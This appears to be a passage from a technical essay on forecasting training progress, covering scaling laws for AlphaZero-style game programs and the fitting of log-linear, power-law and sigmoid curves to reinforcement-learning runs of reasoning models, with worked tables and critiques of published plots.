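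Playing strength follows a similar law as networks grow. Among networks trained until further training barely helped, strength grew as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Having ten times as many parameters therefore added about 350 points, until networks came close to perfect play.

Together, the two laws predict the best network size for a given amount of compute. Along the frontier, strength grows as compute to the power 0.55, and the eventual strength of the networks there grows as their size to the power 0.88. For both to hold, the best size must grow as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, which closely matches what Neumann and Gros observed. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger, and the rest of the increase goes to longer training.

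Two checks support these laws. The compute exponent hardly changed when Neumann and Gros averaged over the six seeds, so it does not depend on picking the best run. The size exponent was almost the same when they rated the Connect Four networks only from games against versions of a perfect solver weakened by varying amounts of randomness. However, a network's error at predicting the outcomes of solved positions changed little with its size and was a poor guide to its playing strength. Forecasters often rely on loss for language models, but for Connect Four they would have to measure strength by playing matches.

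### One run bends away from the frontier

These laws describe the frontier, which is the best result at each compute budget across many runs. A single run, with a network of fixed size, follows a different curve. Jones found that each run's rating follows a roughly S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, rising from the level of random play to a plateau that depends on the network. Small networks reach the frontier at low compute, then fall below it as larger networks achieve higher ratings with the same compute.

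A run's rating curve has the same slope as the frontier where the two touch. The run climbs more steeply than the frontier just before that point, because it is catching up, and less steeply afterwards. Extending a straight line from the steep part of one run therefore gives ratings above the frontier, higher than a network of any size reached with that compute. Extending a line from the first flat part leads to the opposite error, a forecast that the program will never learn.

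The cost of confusing the two curves grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose that a run touches the Connect Four frontier, and that its network can gain at most another 150 points however long it trains. One curve that starts with the frontier's slope and levels off at that limit is

gain = 150 × (1 − m^(−0.64))

where m is the total compute divided by the compute at the time of the forecast. The 150 points are invented, but the slope of 220 points per tenfold increase comes from the measured law. The table compares this run with a forecast that follows the frontier, using the skill score, on which zero means no better than predicting no change.

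| Compute since the forecast | Gain predicted from the frontier | Gain of the fixed network | Predicted score against the old checkpoint | Actual score | Skill of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 66 | 54 | 59% | 58% | 0.77 |
| 10 times | 220 | 116 | 78% | 66% | 0.10 |
| 100 times | 440 | 142 | 93% | 69% | −1.10 |

Over a doubling, the frontier is a good forecast even for a fixed network. Over a tenfold increase, it is hardly better than the last-value forecast, and over a hundredfold increase, much worse. A forecaster can reduce this error by fully training smaller networks of the same design and using the size law to estimate where the large one will level off. If a network with 10,000 parameters levels off at a rating of 1,000, one with 100,000 should level off near 1,350, and the extrapolated line should bend before it reaches that rating.

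An early comparison between a small network and a large one can underestimate the large one's final lead. In Connect Four and Pentago, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size even early in training, but the slope was shallower than at the end.

Real runs often continue well past the point where a larger network would make better use of the compute. Neumann and Gros estimate that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times smaller than their law recommends, and suggest that the long, nearly flat ends of the two systems' training curves may be a sign of this. The estimate is a long extrapolation from small, simple networks playing Connect Four and Pentago to much larger networks of another design playing Go, chess and shogi. The law for Oware implies a much smaller shortfall. There was also a good reason to keep the networks small, since a smaller network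 allows more positions to be examined in the time allotted for a move. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a forecaster who extended the trend from the middle of AlphaZero's training would have predicted larger late gains than its network could make.

### Games in which larger networks played worse

A forecaster would trust these laws more if there were an explanation for them. In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros connect them to how often each position occurs in the games a program plays. They counted positions in Connect Four and Pentago and ranked them from most common to rarest. The frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to 1/n^a, with a between 0.8 and 1.0. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law.

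The rules of the games produce most of the pattern. Every game begins from the same position and then branches, so opening positions recur constantly while most later positions are rare. Players that move at random generate nearly the same curve, so skilled play is not the cause.

An existing theory of language models suggests how such a pattern could lead to a scaling law. In this theory, a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. A larger network can learn more of them, but each new skill is useful less often than the last and adds less to performance. The Connect Four networks behaved partly as the theory predicts. Their errors were smallest on the most common positions, even though these are the hardest to solve by search because nearly the whole game is still to come. However, the errors rose gradually as positions became rarer, whereas the theory assumes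 a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned skills.

The researchers also tested the connection directly by changing how randomly the finished programs chose moves, which altered how often different positions appeared in their games. The exponent of the size law changed along with the frequency curve, even in a range where move quality stayed the same. This is good evidence that frequencies affect the law. But the relation between the two exponents was curved, while the theory predicts a straight line for language models, so nobody can yet count the positions in a new game and calculate how fast a program will improve.

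The size law did not hold in Oware and checkers. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. In both games, players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games lead to the same few endings. Late-game positions are therefore among the most common in the training data, although they matter little for playing strength because even a weak program can solve them by search.

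The large Oware networks predicted the outcomes of these late positions better than smaller networks did, but they were worse on the openings, where strength matters most. The largest network's error on opening positions fell early in training, levelled off, then rose towards the end of the run. Its average error over all positions kept falling because the endings outweighed the openings, so a forecaster who followed only the average would have missed that the network was getting worse at openings.

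Neumann and Gros think the common endings cause the problem, but they have not proved it. The pattern is harder to see in checkers, and removing late positions from the training data is not enough to fix Oware. In their earlier study, they suspected that the cause was how the Oware program reads the board, as counts of seeds instead of yes-or-no entries. They had seen large networks fail at a toy problem with similar inputs, and had fixed it by requiring each new network to beat the current one before it could generate training games. The small and medium networks followed a clean line up to the size at which the trend reversed, so someone extending that line to a larger network would have had no warning from the ratings.

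### A long Go run in public

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) provides a useful test at larger scale. The team at Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go and released the program with data from the whole training run. They trained a 20-block network for 1.5 million steps on about 20 million self-play games, using about 2,000 GPUs over 16 days. The team estimates that the network passed the best human players after nine days.

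Forecasting this run from its first fifth would have been difficult. The learning rate was 0.01 for the first 500,000 steps, 0.001 for the next 500,000 and 0.0001 for the rest, so a forecaster at 300,000 steps would have seen only the first setting. The program also became weaker from 300,000 to 400,000 steps.

The usual self-play rating, which came only from matches between consecutive checkpoints, did not reveal this decline. The researchers detected it by having all the checkpoints play each other and calculating a rating that gives most weight to the opponents that are hardest to exploit. The same network also received a higher final self-play rating when the researchers compared checkpoints every 25,000 steps than when they compared them every 50,000 steps, so a forecast of that rating would have to specify the spacing.

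The program's results against other opponents also varied widely from one checkpoint to the next, and lowering the learning rate did not stop this. For the final version, the team chose the checkpoint from 1.29 million steps, well before the end of the run. This checkpoint was about 150 points stronger than an earlier prototype that had beaten four leading professionals by 20 games to 0.

Doubling the number of positions that this final version examined per move still added about 200 points. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's capacity was limiting its strength, which fits the picture of a fixed network falling behind the frontier. The ELF OpenGo network also learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. A ladder is a chase that can run diagonally across the whole Go board, and a player has to look many moves ahead to see who will win it. Human beginners learn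 ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. A program can therefore reach a superhuman rating on schedule while still lacking a skill that a forecaster would have expected it to learn much earlier.

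## Extending a straight line through a reasoning model's scores

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually receive pass rates instead of Elo ratings, but forecasters extend both kinds of score in much the same way. The simplest formula for a pass rate during RL is the log-linear law,

R(C) = R₀ + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

where C is the compute spent on RL so far, C_ref is a reference amount, R₀ is the score at that amount, and b is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. A forecaster picks the R₀ and b that bring the line closest to the scores measured so far, then reads later scores off the line. Changing C_ref changes R₀ but not the forecast. If the law holds, two numbers estimated early in a run fix the score at every later point.

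Suppose a model scores 60% and has been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. The line predicts 63% at twice the compute, 70% at 10 times and 80% at 100 times. At 10,000 times it reaches 100%, and at 100,000 times it gives 110%, which is impossible. The true curve must bend before then, but the formula doesn't show where. A steeper line fails sooner, so at 20 points per tenfold increase, the same model would reach 100% at 100 times the compute.

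Within a single run, noise is often a bigger problem than the limit. Compute grows fivefold from the 20% mark to the end, so this model should gain 7 points. Suppose each measured score has an independent random error of 1.1 points, as on a 30-problem exam with 32 answers per problem. Even if the true trend is straight, a line through two checkpoints, at 2% and 20% of the run's compute, then predicts the final score with a standard error of 2.0 points. Measuring more checkpoints in between reduces this error.

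A close fit to past scores is weak evidence that the trend is a straight line. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, a straight line and an S-shaped curve each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the scores on average (an R² above 0.99). Both also predicted the later mathematics scores well, but a doubling of compute is too small an increase to show which shape is right.

### The o1 and o3 plots

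OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, made the straight line a familiar picture of RL. It plotted o1's pass@1 on AIME against the compute used in RL training and, separately, against the compute used while answering. In both plots, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so readers could see that accuracy rose but not how much compute the gains took. The plots also had no error bars, although the exam has only 30 problems. OpenAI also published no forecast made before it knew the later scores. The plots therefore showed that a line could describe o1's past scores, but not whether it could have predicted them.

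Ord later estimated the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* The plots cover about a 100-fold increase in both RL training and thinking time, which a later version with relative numbers confirmed. RL training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66% over that range, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Extra thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.

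In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that the company had increased training compute by another factor of ten. A plot in the launch video covered three tenfold increases for o1 and a fourth for o3. Ord reads it as rising from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, and takes the similar slope as some confirmation of the trend. But three of the four increases are again from o1, so the second plot adds less evidence than its range suggests.

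The last stretch of the line also goes from one model, o1, to another, o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3's lead to more RL. Better training problems or methods could also have contributed, and a plot of score against compute cannot separate these causes. It was also unclear what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that it measured only RL compute, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

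### Muse Spark and the choice of axis

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the company's RL now delivers "smooth, predictable gains". One plot shows log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, and another shows accuracy rising smoothly on held-out tasks. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning, and that the gains carry over to new tasks.

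The held-out plot is the more informative of the two, since a model can improve on its training problems just by practising them. The pass@16 curve is weaker evidence because 16 attempts may be too few to reveal the decline that Yue and colleagues found on training problems at 256 attempts. Like OpenAI, Meta showed finished curves without an advance forecast, so "predictable" here means that the curves were smooth.

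The horizontal axis is also a problem, because Meta measured compute in training steps. Muse Spark's training penalised long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again. If the answers in training followed the same pattern, the compute per step fell and then rose during the run, and a line that is straight when plotted against steps would bend when plotted against compute.

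Some teams plot scores against answer length. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, validation accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens across successive checkpoints. The team proposes using this line to compare training recipes early, without running each to the end, but regards the pattern as specific to its own setup. Muse Spark supports that caution, because its answers got shorter during one phase of training. In such a phase, later checkpoints move backwards along the length axis, and a forecaster can no longer use the plot to predict progress.

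Microsoft AI removed one source of bends in the line by keeping the learning rate almost constant, whereas AlphaZero's runs had several large cuts to it. Microsoft AI also averaged each plotted score over three neighbouring checkpoints, which reduces noise. However, the team doubled the maximum answer length four times, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. A forecaster extending the line from the 8,000-token stage would have had to assume that these planned doublings would not change its slope.

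### A power law for failures

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested extrapolation more systematically. They used RL to train 63 models on about 50,000 mathematics problems, mainly with the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They repeated each configuration three times and measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems. Their law is

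log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters, X is either compute or the amount of training data, k(N) is the slope and E(N) sets the starting level. This is a straight line too, but both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so the pass rate gains fewer and fewer points and never exceeds 100%.

The table applies this law to the earlier example of a model at 60%. Both forecasts start at a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase, which requires k = 0.109. This value is between those fitted for the 32-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter base models (the versions without instruction training).

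| Compute, compared with now | Log-linear law | Power law for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 10 times | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| 100 times | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| 10,000 times | 100.0% | 85.3% |

The choice between these formulas barely affects a forecast over the last four-fifths of a run, but it moves a forecast over a hundredfold increase by more than four points. The power law can also be too optimistic, because its only ceiling is 100%.

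Larger models learned faster, but with diminishing returns. Tan and colleagues describe the slope as

k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

so that k is half its maximum when the model has N₀ parameters and approaches K_max for very large models. For the base models, one fit gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. With those values, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 1% of the failures of the smallest model, 10% for the 7-billion model and 23% for the 72-billion one.

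The team fitted the law to the early steps of a run to predict the rest of it. They also fitted it to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used the result to calculate the slope for a 72-billion-parameter model. R² was at least 0.994 in every case. In an appendix, they fitted an S-shaped formula to the first 30% of each run's steps, and it closely matched the rest.

These results are less impressive than the high R² values make them look. Final failure rates ranged from 44% for the largest base model to 94% for the smallest, so a formula can reach a high R² mostly by capturing the differences between models. If the calculation pooled all the sizes, an R² of 0.996 would allow typical errors of about 1.2 points. Under the fitted law, the largest base model improved by 6 to 7 points over the last 70% of its run, so a forecast with a 1.2-point error would easily beat the last-value forecast,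 which predicts no change. The smallest improved by less than 1 point, so for that model the last-value forecast would be more accurate.

The final failure rate also varied between repeated runs of the same Qwen2.5 model, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.5 points. The standard deviation was 4.2 points for the largest Llama 3 model, which the team trained to check the law on another model family.

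The law also gives only a partial forecast for a larger model, because it has a formula for the slope but none for E(N). Predicting a score for a new size therefore takes at least one measurement of that model. For the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models, the fit to smaller models and the fit to early steps both give a slope of 0.103 at 72 billion parameters. But the first fit gives K_max = 0.144 and the second gives 0.128, so their predictions would differ for much larger models. Llama 3 followed a law of the same form with a shallower slope, so a forecaster has to measure the slope again for each family.

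These results come from short runs. With 512 problems per step, one pass through the data takes about 100 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tan and colleagues also presented the problems in order of increasing difficulty, so part of the slope may reflect that ordering. When they repeated a smaller set of problems, up to 25 repetitions did no noticeable harm, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit. A developer who extends a run by reusing the same problems could therefore see the curve bend long before the score approaches 100%.

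### Predicting the line before RL begins

The scores from a short run usually aren't enough to predict where they will level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that an S-shaped curve shows its ceiling only late in training. Before then, a run that will level off at 70% and one that will level off at 90% can have nearly identical scores, so a fitted ceiling is little more than a guess. The team instead uses a first-order approximation, replacing the curve with its tangent over the measured range. The tangent has the same form as the log-linear law, but here b is the slope in this part of the run and may be different later.

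Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. They fitted lines to 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

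Across the runs, models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at a low level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest. Loss predicted these scores better than it predicted the scores just before RL. A team with several pretrained models could therefore use loss to choose the most promising one before running any RL. But rank correlation only measures how well the order matches, so even 0.99 does not guarantee accurate predictions of the scores themselves.

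Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84, so the amount of data accounted for about 70% of the variation in slope. Larger models improved slightly faster given the same data. The researchers combined these relationships into one formula and tested it by leaving out each run in turn. Given the actual pretraining loss, the formula predicted that run's RL curve well.

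The method did not work on easy puzzles, because strong models were already close to their maximum score and their fitted slopes came out too low. The main analysis therefore uses only puzzles of intermediate difficulty. The results are for pass@1, but for the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and ran RL from 14 checkpoints, taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Lower loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and more pretraining again went with a steeper slope. However, all 14 checkpoints came from a single pretraining run of a small model, so it remains unclear how well loss would predict scores after RL across models that differ in data and design.

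### Steady progress or a steeply rising cost

On these axes, a straight line means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, argues that the logarithmic axis makes disappointing returns look good. Merely sampling many answers and keeping the best one gives a similar, nearly straight line between about 20% and 80% on many benchmarks, so a straight line is not evidence that a training method is efficient.

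Ord begins his argument about RL with the slopes of the o1 plots. Scores rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much, but extra thinking time achieves the same gain with 100 times as much compute. Much of the benefit of RL also comes from teaching models to use longer answers, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

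Early RL seemed cheap because it was a tiny part of the total training cost. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to that total. Going from 10% to 100% adds 82%, and going from 100% to ten times pretraining compute multiplies the total by 5.5. On a straight line, each of these tenfold increases adds the same number of points to the score. Ord estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute. In November 2025, he expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps before RL became too expensive to scale much further.

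Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but doubts the numbers. The slopes come from a few dots on plots with missing axis labels, and from a time when RL took so little compute that OpenAI had little reason to use it efficiently. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments at much smaller scale, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used. Doubling the slope from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase in compute means that the rise from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the compute instead of 10,000.

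The cost of using models also falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from that December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

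Growing compute budgets strengthen the case for steady progress. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, that growth adds about 9 points a year even if methods never improve. Better pretraining also helps, since models with better pretraining had higher scores and steeper slopes in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

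Ord's arithmetic is right for a fixed training method, but it is a poor basis for predicting the whole industry because developers keep changing their methods. It applies much better to a single run, where the method mostly stays the same. If a run of 100,000 GPU-hours gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, its last 50,000 hours add only 3 points. Whether those hours are worth paying for depends on what the score measures. If it measures how often an agent gets each step right, a rise from 95% to 98% increases the agent's chance of completing a task of 20 independent steps from 36% to 67%.

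## Fitting a curve that levels off

A model's pass rate can't exceed 100%, and in most runs it levels off well below that, so a straight line eventually stops fitting. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, can capture this leveling off. Khatri and colleagues used one to extrapolate RL runs in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and other teams have since adopted their formula. The study also produced ScaleRL, a training recipe (the full set of choices about how to run the training) that the team selected partly because its progress was predictable.

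### Four numbers and two simpler curves

The formula gives the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The curve starts at R₀ and levels off at A, so the total gain available is A − R₀. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B sets the steepness. Going from a quarter of the gain to three quarters takes 9^(1/B) times as much compute, which is ninefold when B is 1 and 3.6-fold when B is 1.7. All four values are specific to the model, the set of problems and the training recipe.

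The formula contains both of the simpler laws that forecasters use. Let x be the natural logarithm of C/C_mid, and let f be the share of the total gain made so far. Then f = 1/(1 + e^(−Bx)), and the slope of the curve on a logarithmic compute axis is

dR/dx = (A − R₀) × B × f × (1 − f)

The product f(1 − f) peaks at f = ½ and changes very little around that point, so the middle of the curve is nearly straight. Its tangent there is

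R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (½ + Bx/4)

which is the log-linear law again, with a gain of about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) for each tenfold increase in compute. Between the quarter and three-quarter marks, this line is never off by more than 2.5% of the total gain.

Near the top, (C_mid/C)^B is small. Since 1/(1 + u) is close to 1 − u when u is small, the curve becomes

R ≈ A − (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

This is a power law in which each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by 2^B, or about 3.2 when B is 1.7. The ceiling can be far below 100%, unlike in the power law for failures that Tan and colleagues fitted.

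### How the team fitted the curve

In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and scored it on 1,000 problems held out from that set. They excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit, roughly one pass through the training problems, because pass rates rose quickly and almost linearly during that period before settling into the S-shape. Less stable recipes also tended to stall temporarily early on, which would have distorted the fit.

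Fitting A, B and C_mid together is difficult, so the team used a grid search. They tried every ceiling A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, and found the best B for each pair. They then kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. This search cannot return a ceiling above 0.800, so a fitted ceiling at the edge of the grid would be little evidence of where the scores actually level off.

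For the largest run, the search returned a ceiling of 0.645, well inside the grid. The ceiling was the same whether the fitting window started at zero, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours, with the end fixed at 50,000. A power law was much less stable. Its ceiling was 1.0 when the window started at 1,500 hours and 0.74 when it started at 5,000. It gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late scores, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 hours.

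The shapes of the two curves explain the difference. On a logarithmic compute axis, a power law flattens throughout, while a sigmoid gets steeper until its midpoint, which in this run came at 10,909 GPU-hours, and then flattens. Both windows therefore include a stretch in which progress was still speeding up. A power law can fit these scores closely only if it flattens very slowly, which requires a high ceiling.

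### How much was left to forecast

The 100,000-GPU-hour run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, with a batch of 2,048 answers at each step, compared with the study's usual 768. The team fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. It made similar forecasts for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting the scores up to 16,000 hours and predicting those up to 45,000, and for a series of smaller runs, fitting up to 8,000 hours and predicting up to 16,000. The later scores followed the curves closely each time.

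We can calculate how much each run still had to gain from the published values of A, B and C_mid. The share of the gain already made depends only on B and C_mid. Converting that share into points also requires the starting level, R₀. Khatri and colleagues do not list R₀, so the last column of this table assumes it is 30%.

| Run | Hours used for the fit | Share of total gain made by then | End of forecast, in hours | Share made by the end | Points left to gain (R₀ assumed 30%) |
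|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model, usual batch | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% | 2.2 |
| 8-billion model, large batch | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% | 1.6 |
| Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% | 3.3 |

According to the fitted curve, all three forecasts began after the run had made at least nine tenths of the gain it would ever make. In the largest run, the forecast covered a rise from 62.1% to 63.7%. If the starting level was 20% or 40%, the remaining gain was 2.1 or 1.2 points, respectively. A gain that small is still measurable, because sampling noise on a fixed set of 1,000 problems with 16 attempts each is only about 0.3 points. But a forecast that simply repeated the last observed value, 62.1%, would have missed the final score by only a couple of points.

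To beat the last value as a forecast, the sigmoid had to be accurate to within about a point, and the team's refits suggest that it was. Including the run's first 1,500 hours in the fit did not change the ceiling. Including the second 50,000 hours raised the ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655 and lowered B from 1.70 to 1.56, so the later scores were probably a little higher than the forecast. If the original and refitted curves agree at 50,000 hours and the refitted one describes what happened, the run ended at 64.3%, 0.5 points above the forecast and 2.2 points above the last value. That gives a skill score of about 0.75, or between about 0.7 and 0.8 for starting levels from 20% to 40%.

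A straight line would have done much worse, even over a single doubling of compute. On the fitted curve, the pass rate rose from 57.7% at 25,000 hours to 62.1% at 50,000. A line through those two points reaches 66.4% at 100,000 hours, which is 2.2 points too high and no better than predicting no change.

An earlier forecast would have been a harder test. At 20,000 hours, a fifth of the way through, the model had made 74% of its total gain and had about 8 points left to gain. Every fitting window the team reports for this run ends at 50,000 hours or later, so the successful forecast from the halfway mark is little evidence of how well a forecast from the 20% mark would do.

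The ceiling is also less certain than the score at 100,000 hours. Nobody can observe it directly, and doubling the data moved the estimate by a point. To see how much it varies from run to run, Khatri and colleagues trained the model three times with the same recipe and usual batch size. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, and the team adopted 2 points as its margin of error. Two recipes whose ceilings differ by less than that may therefore be equally good. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and they were far shorter than the 100,000-hour run.

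A margin of 2 points is still small enough for deciding which recipe to run for longer, which Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) sees as the main use of these curves. According to the commentary, a model often makes about 80% of its accuracy gain in the first few steps, so the choice of recipe mostly affects the last few percentage points. It also notes that Khatri and colleagues did not vary the source of the mathematics problems or show how to choose the model from which RL starts. Either the problems or the starting model could change the ceiling, and a curve fitted on one set of problems cannot predict how harder problems would change it.

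### Two curves that agree early and end far apart

An early fit can fail because very different ceilings produce almost the same early scores. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

The early part of the curve depends on A and C_mid only through the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B. Doubling both the total gain, A − R₀, and C_mid^B leaves it unchanged, so early scores cannot distinguish a low ceiling reached soon from a high one reached much later.

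The problem persists almost up to the midpoint. The next table compares two invented runs that both start at 30%. The first has A = 0.60, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 10,000, and the second has A = 0.75, B = 1.34 and C_mid = 16,300.

| GPU-hours | Run with a 60% ceiling | Run with a 75% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| 3,000 | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| 6,000 | 39.5% | 39.3% |
| 8,000 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
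| 16,000 | 50.1% | 52.2% |
| 40,000 | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| 100,000 | 59.1% | 71.4% |

Between 1,500 and 8,000 hours, the curves never differ by more than 0.2 points, which is less than the noise in a single checkpoint's score even with 16,000 attempts. They are 2 points apart at 16,000 hours and 12 points apart at 100,000 hours. A forecaster at 8,000 hours who reports only the best-fitting ceiling leaves out nearly all of this uncertainty.

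This is why Shen and colleagues relied on straight lines in their chess experiments. Of the model sizes they trained with RL, only the smallest, with 20 million parameters, gave them enough data to determine the sigmoid. For that model, pretraining loss predicted the fitted ceilings as well as the scores at a given amount of compute.

Checking whether a fit is stable helps, but the check has to remove enough data. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to results from a system that learns to write computer-checkable mathematical proofs. One copy of a language model invents practice theorems and another tries to prove them. The score is the share of 3,323 target theorems that the system has proved at least once. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. But the last 30% of a run covers only a 1.4-fold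 increase in compute, which is a short stretch on a logarithmic axis. This kind of score also never falls, so its curve is smoother than a pass-rate curve. The team sensibly treats the fitted ceilings as a supplement to long training runs, not a replacement.

### How one recipe overtakes another

The formula has separate numbers for the ceiling and the speed of learning, so a recipe that learns quickly can still finish behind a slower one. Khatri and colleagues found this when they changed the batch size and the maximum answer length. The table uses their fitted values and again assumes every run starts at 30%.

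| Recipe | A | B | C_mid | Score at 10,000 hours | Score at 50,000 hours | Score at 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 58.9% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Batches of 2,048 answers | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 46.0% | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 45.3% | 62.6% | 64.0% |

At 10,000 hours, the usual settings are 13 points ahead. The curve for longer answers overtakes them at about 35,000 hours, and the curve for larger batches at about 38,000. Assuming a starting level of 20% or 40% moves these crossing points to anywhere between 28,000 and 45,000 hours. The final order does not change, because it depends on the ceilings.

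Larger batches and longer answers both make each training step use more compute, which helps to explain the slow start. A larger batch uses more compute on answers before the model changes. Raising the answer limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 can let the model solve problems that need longer answers, but those answers take more compute to generate.

A team that compared these recipes at 10,000 hours and kept the leader would have chosen the worst of the three. Fitting a sigmoid to each run at that point would not reliably have prevented the mistake, because the slower runs had not yet reached their midpoints and their ceilings were still almost impossible to determine. A team has to train a slower run well past its midpoint, even while it looks like the weaker choice, before a fitted curve can predict that it will overtake the leader.

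The smaller-batch runs stopped improving early on other benchmarks, although their pass rates on held-out problems were still rising. Even a perfect forecast of the held-out pass rate would not have predicted that plateau.

Some choices affected the ceiling much more than others, and one of the most important was the loss, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. Khatri and colleagues compared losses that differ mainly in how they limit the influence of answers that the model has become more or less likely to write since it generated them. Switching from the loss in a popular recipe called DAPO to either of two newer losses raised the ceiling considerably. With DAPO's loss, even changing the threshold at which the limit applies moved the ceiling.

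Numerical precision also affected the ceiling. RL systems often use different software to generate answers and to train on them, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

That 9-point gain came from an early version of the recipe. When the team later removed design choices, including the precision fix, one at a time from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the ceilings all stayed within the 2-point margin. Most of the choices affected only how quickly the run approached its ceiling. The benefit of a change therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, so a forecaster cannot add up improvements measured separately.

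Comparing speeds also takes care because A and B can compensate for each other in a fit, so a slightly higher ceiling often comes with a slightly lower B. The team therefore set A to the average for all the runs with similar ceilings and fitted B again. ScaleRL then had a B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for the version with DAPO's loss.

Khatri and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that a team cannot "fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer". But it can change the recipe. Bailey and colleagues' proof-writing system started from the same model as their best ordinary RL recipe and passed that recipe's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds of training, so the ceiling was a limit of the recipe rather than the model.

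### Predictable runs are stable runs

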